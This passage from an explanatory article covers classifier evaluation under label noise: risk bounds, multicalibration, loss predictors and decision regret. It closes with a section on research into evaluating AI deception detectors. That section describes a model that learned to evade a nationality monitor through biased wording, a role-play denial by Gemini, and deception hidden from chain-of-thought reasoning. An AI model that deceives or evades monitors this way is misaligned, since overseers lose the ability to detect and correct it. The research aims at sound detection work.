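| True η(x) | Minimum average length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 |

These limits don't depend on the sample size. An interval for the conditional risk of answering 1 has the same length as one for η(x), because that risk is 1 − η(x). For η(x) = 0.8, the guarantee allows little more than the statement that the risk is between 0 and 1. Barber also constructs intervals that approach the limits when η(x) can be estimated well, so the limits are close to the best possible.

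Assuming that η(x) changes smoothly makes narrower intervals possible, but getting them may take a lot of data. Barber cites a standard result that if η(x) can't change faster than a fixed rate, averaging over nearest neighbours gives an error that shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of features. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with two features and 4,096 times as much with ten. The error can shrink much faster if the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions. If x consists of a few categories, so that the same x occurs many times, the evaluator can estimate η(x) by counting the labels at each x.

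### Averages over groups

Estimating a classifier's average risk over a group doesn't require assuming smoothness. If a random sample of 400 women from some group has trusted labels and the classifier is wrong about 80 of them, its risk in that group is 20%, give or take about four points. The conditional risk for any particular woman in the group may be far from 20%.

An evaluator can check many overlapping groups at once, such as women over 60, women with dense tissue, and women over 60 with dense tissue. A classifier's probabilities are multicalibrated if they match the true frequencies within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that depend on the stated probability. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which allows errors in different groups to cancel.

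*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) connects multicalibration to predicting a classifier's loss at x. A classifier that gives a probability p of class 1 implies an estimate of its own loss. For squared loss, this is p(1 − p), the expected loss if p is right. An evaluator could also train a second model on labelled cases to predict the classifier's loss from x. Gollakota and colleagues ask when this second model predicts the loss better than the classifier's own estimate does.

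Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to everyone in two equally large groups, but the true rates are 0.9 in one group and 0.7 in the other. The classifier is perfectly calibrated overall, and its probabilities imply an expected squared loss of 0.16 for everyone. The actual expected losses are 0.10 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. A loss predictor with access to group membership could learn these losses, which would also show that the probabilities are wrong in both groups.

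The connection is general because the actual squared loss minus the classifier's own estimate equals (Y − p)(1 − 2p). A model can predict this difference only if it can predict Y − p, which requires finding cases where the probabilities are systematically too high or too low. Gollakota and colleagues prove that if a loss predictor reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimates by δ, the classifier has a multicalibration error of at least δ/2 for a matching collection of groups. Conversely, if the multicalibration error is α, some loss predictor can reduce the mean squared error by at least α².

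Failing to train a better loss predictor supports using the classifier's own loss estimates, but only relative to the kinds of model people have tried and the features those models used. A hospital with access to patients' histories, for example, might train a better one. Comparing loss predictions also cannot reveal a wrong probability when the classifier outputs p = 0.5. The squared loss there is 0.25 whichever class is true, so the loss estimate is right even if the probability is badly wrong.

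Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on public credit default and bank marketing datasets, with six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor. Loss predictors had a greater advantage when the classifier's worst calibration error over 13 to 15 groups was larger, and they had almost no advantage for the well-calibrated classifiers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to 0-1 loss, for classifiers that can decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong.

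The theorem and the tests both assume that the recorded labels are correct. Suppose every case in the 80% region is a true 1 and the classifier gives each of them a probability of 1, so its true loss is zero. A loss predictor trained on the noisy labels would still learn to predict 0.2, which would wrongly suggest that the classifier is miscalibrated.

### A bound that survives

An upper limit on label errors at x still gives a useful guarantee. Suppose the label at x is wrong with probability at most ε. The 0-1 loss against the true class can differ from the 0-1 loss against the label only when the two classes differ, and then by at most 1. Therefore

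|P(f(x) ≠ Y | x) − P(f(x) ≠ Ỹ | x)| ≤ P(Y ≠ Ỹ | x) ≤ ε

The true conditional risk is within ε of the noisy one for any number of classes and any pattern of errors, including mistakes that the classifier and the labeller share. In the 80% region, the noisy risk of answering 1 is 0.2, so the true risk is between 0.15 and 0.25 if ε = 0.05, and between 0 and 0.4 if ε = 0.2. Lam and Stork's bounds for a whole test set are closely related.

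The bound is too wide for measuring the risk of a good classifier. If the noisy risk is 0.03 and ε is 0.05, the true risk could be anything from 0 to 0.08. Comparing two classifiers over a whole test set is even harder, because a wrong label can make a correct prediction count as an error and an incorrect one count as correct, changing the difference between the classifiers' losses by 2. If 5% of labels are wrong, the measured difference between their error rates can be off by up to 10 percentage points.

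Choosing the best answer at a given x can require much less information than finding that answer's exact risk. With two classes and 0-1 loss, answering 1 is better whenever its risk is below one half. In the 80% region, that risk is at most 0.2 + ε, so 1 is certainly the better answer for any ε below 0.3, even though its exact risk may be very uncertain.

Unequal losses widen the bound. If a missed cancer has a loss of 20, a wrong label can change the loss of answering "no cancer" by 20, so the bound becomes 20ε. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 1, which equals the loss of a false alarm. For log loss, the bound on a forecast of 0.99 is about 4.6ε, and it grows without limit as the forecast approaches 1.

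The limit ε also has to hold at this particular x. The first Danish radiologist was wrong about 3.2% of women overall. But for the mammogram with η(x) = 0.3, that reader's average flip rates imply a 12% chance of a wrong label, and using the sensitivity for the densest tissue raises it to about 19%. An average error rate limits how many cases can have a high error rate, but it doesn't identify them. If 3% of labels are wrong overall, at most 15% of cases can have an error rate of 20% or more, because a larger share would by itself make more than 3% of labels wrong.

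ε can't be determined from the noisy labels alone, since the 80% region is compatible with both ε = 0 and ε = 0.2. Diochnos describes how to estimate a limit from noisy data when the noise is uniform, but the method assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Otherwise the limit has to come from a calibration set or knowledge of how people made the labels.

### Correct error rates, unknown errors

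Even if we know the flip rates exactly, we don't know which labels are wrong. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how this affects the people a classifier makes decisions about. They describe a patient whose label might be wrong as subject to a "lottery of mistakes".

Nagaraj and colleagues count a "regret" whenever the evaluator is mistaken about whether a prediction is correct. If the evaluator judges predictions by the recorded labels, this happens exactly when the label is wrong. The expected regret for a case is therefore the probability that its label is wrong, given x and the recorded label, and no choice of classifier can reduce it. They say that the only ways to avoid regret are to make fewer predictions or to obtain better labels.

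In one example, 10% of patients have a disease and the labels miss 10% of those who have it, so 1% of all labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 patients, 910 have a negative label and 10 of those are ill. An evaluator who knows only the flip rates and how common the disease is would give each of the 910 the same 1.1% chance of being ill. The evaluator can correct the overall error rate accurately but cannot tell which ten labels are wrong.

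Nagaraj and colleagues argue that training with a corrected loss like the one Natarajan and colleagues proposed amounts to fitting the single most likely set of label errors. For these patients, each label is more likely to be correct than wrong, so the most likely set contains no errors. Yet the probability that all 910 negative labels are correct is less than 1 in 20,000.

One proposed method estimates how vulnerable each prediction is to label errors. It uses the noise rates to draw a plausible set of label errors, reverses those errors, and trains a new model on the resulting data. It repeats this many times and rejects draws with an implausible number of errors. A case's "ambiguity" is how often the new models contradict its plausible labels. Doctors could then review the most ambiguous cases or withhold predictions for them.

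Simulating label errors can identify cases where the predictions are fragile, but the results depend on the noise model. Nagaraj and colleagues assume that this model is correct and that every label is more likely to be right than wrong. If the real errors are concentrated in dense tissue and the noise model spreads them evenly over all patients with the disease, the simulation will assign errors to the wrong cases. Correcting this requires flip rates and class probabilities that vary with x, and one noisy label per case isn't enough to determine them.

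### Detecting deception in AI systems

For some tasks, even the trusted labels that would resolve these problems are hard to define or obtain. One such task is detecting strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such examples don't yet exist, because the labels depend on a model's beliefs and goals as well as on its words.

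One difficulty is telling whether a model is following a strategy or a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that learned to summarise loan applications under a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The training data favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and the model learned to describe the others in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. The summaries would look the same whether the model was planning to conceal information or had just learned a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

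Role-play also makes it hard to label a reply as honest or dishonest. In one item from MASK, a test of honesty for language models, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in a reply full of stage directions about the agent's posture and gaze. MASK's procedure would label this reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, the larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing.

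A detector's error rate can depend on whether role-play counts as deception. Suppose a test has 100 honest transcripts and 100 labelled deceptive, of which 60 are role-play. A detector flags only the 40 deceptive transcripts that aren't role-play. Its error rate is 30% if role-play counts as deception and zero if it doesn't. More careful annotators wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the label should mean.

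Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to talk out of this identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but someone who labeled it using Gemini's answer in another conversation would mark it as a lie.

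A broader target is any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce, but the labels still depend on the model's beliefs, and role-play remains ambiguous. Smith and colleagues also consider labelling transcripts by the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. An explicit plan to deceive is usually clear evidence of deception, but the absence of one doesn't show that the model is honest, because written reasoning can omit the factors that actually determine the answer.

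Labels based on the chain of thought therefore have errors that depend strongly on x. They are reliable when a model writes down its plan and always wrong when it deceives without writing one down. Suppose a test contains 100 deceptive transcripts, of which 60 include a written plan. A detector that recognises only written plans has a measured sensitivity of 100% and a true sensitivity of 60%. A better detector that finds all 100 is recorded as having 40 false alarms. Nobody can correct these scores without knowing how often models deceive without a written plan, and measuring that requires the kind of detector being tested.

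Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly and observing whether the model's behaviour changes with what its audience is likely to believe. Giving false answers only when they could achieve something is better evidence of strategy than giving them whenever a trigger phrase appears. Asking the model what it believes, and checking that its answers stay consistent when the question is rephrased, often works too. But asking is least reliable when it matters most, because a model that is maintaining a lie may also lie about its beliefs.
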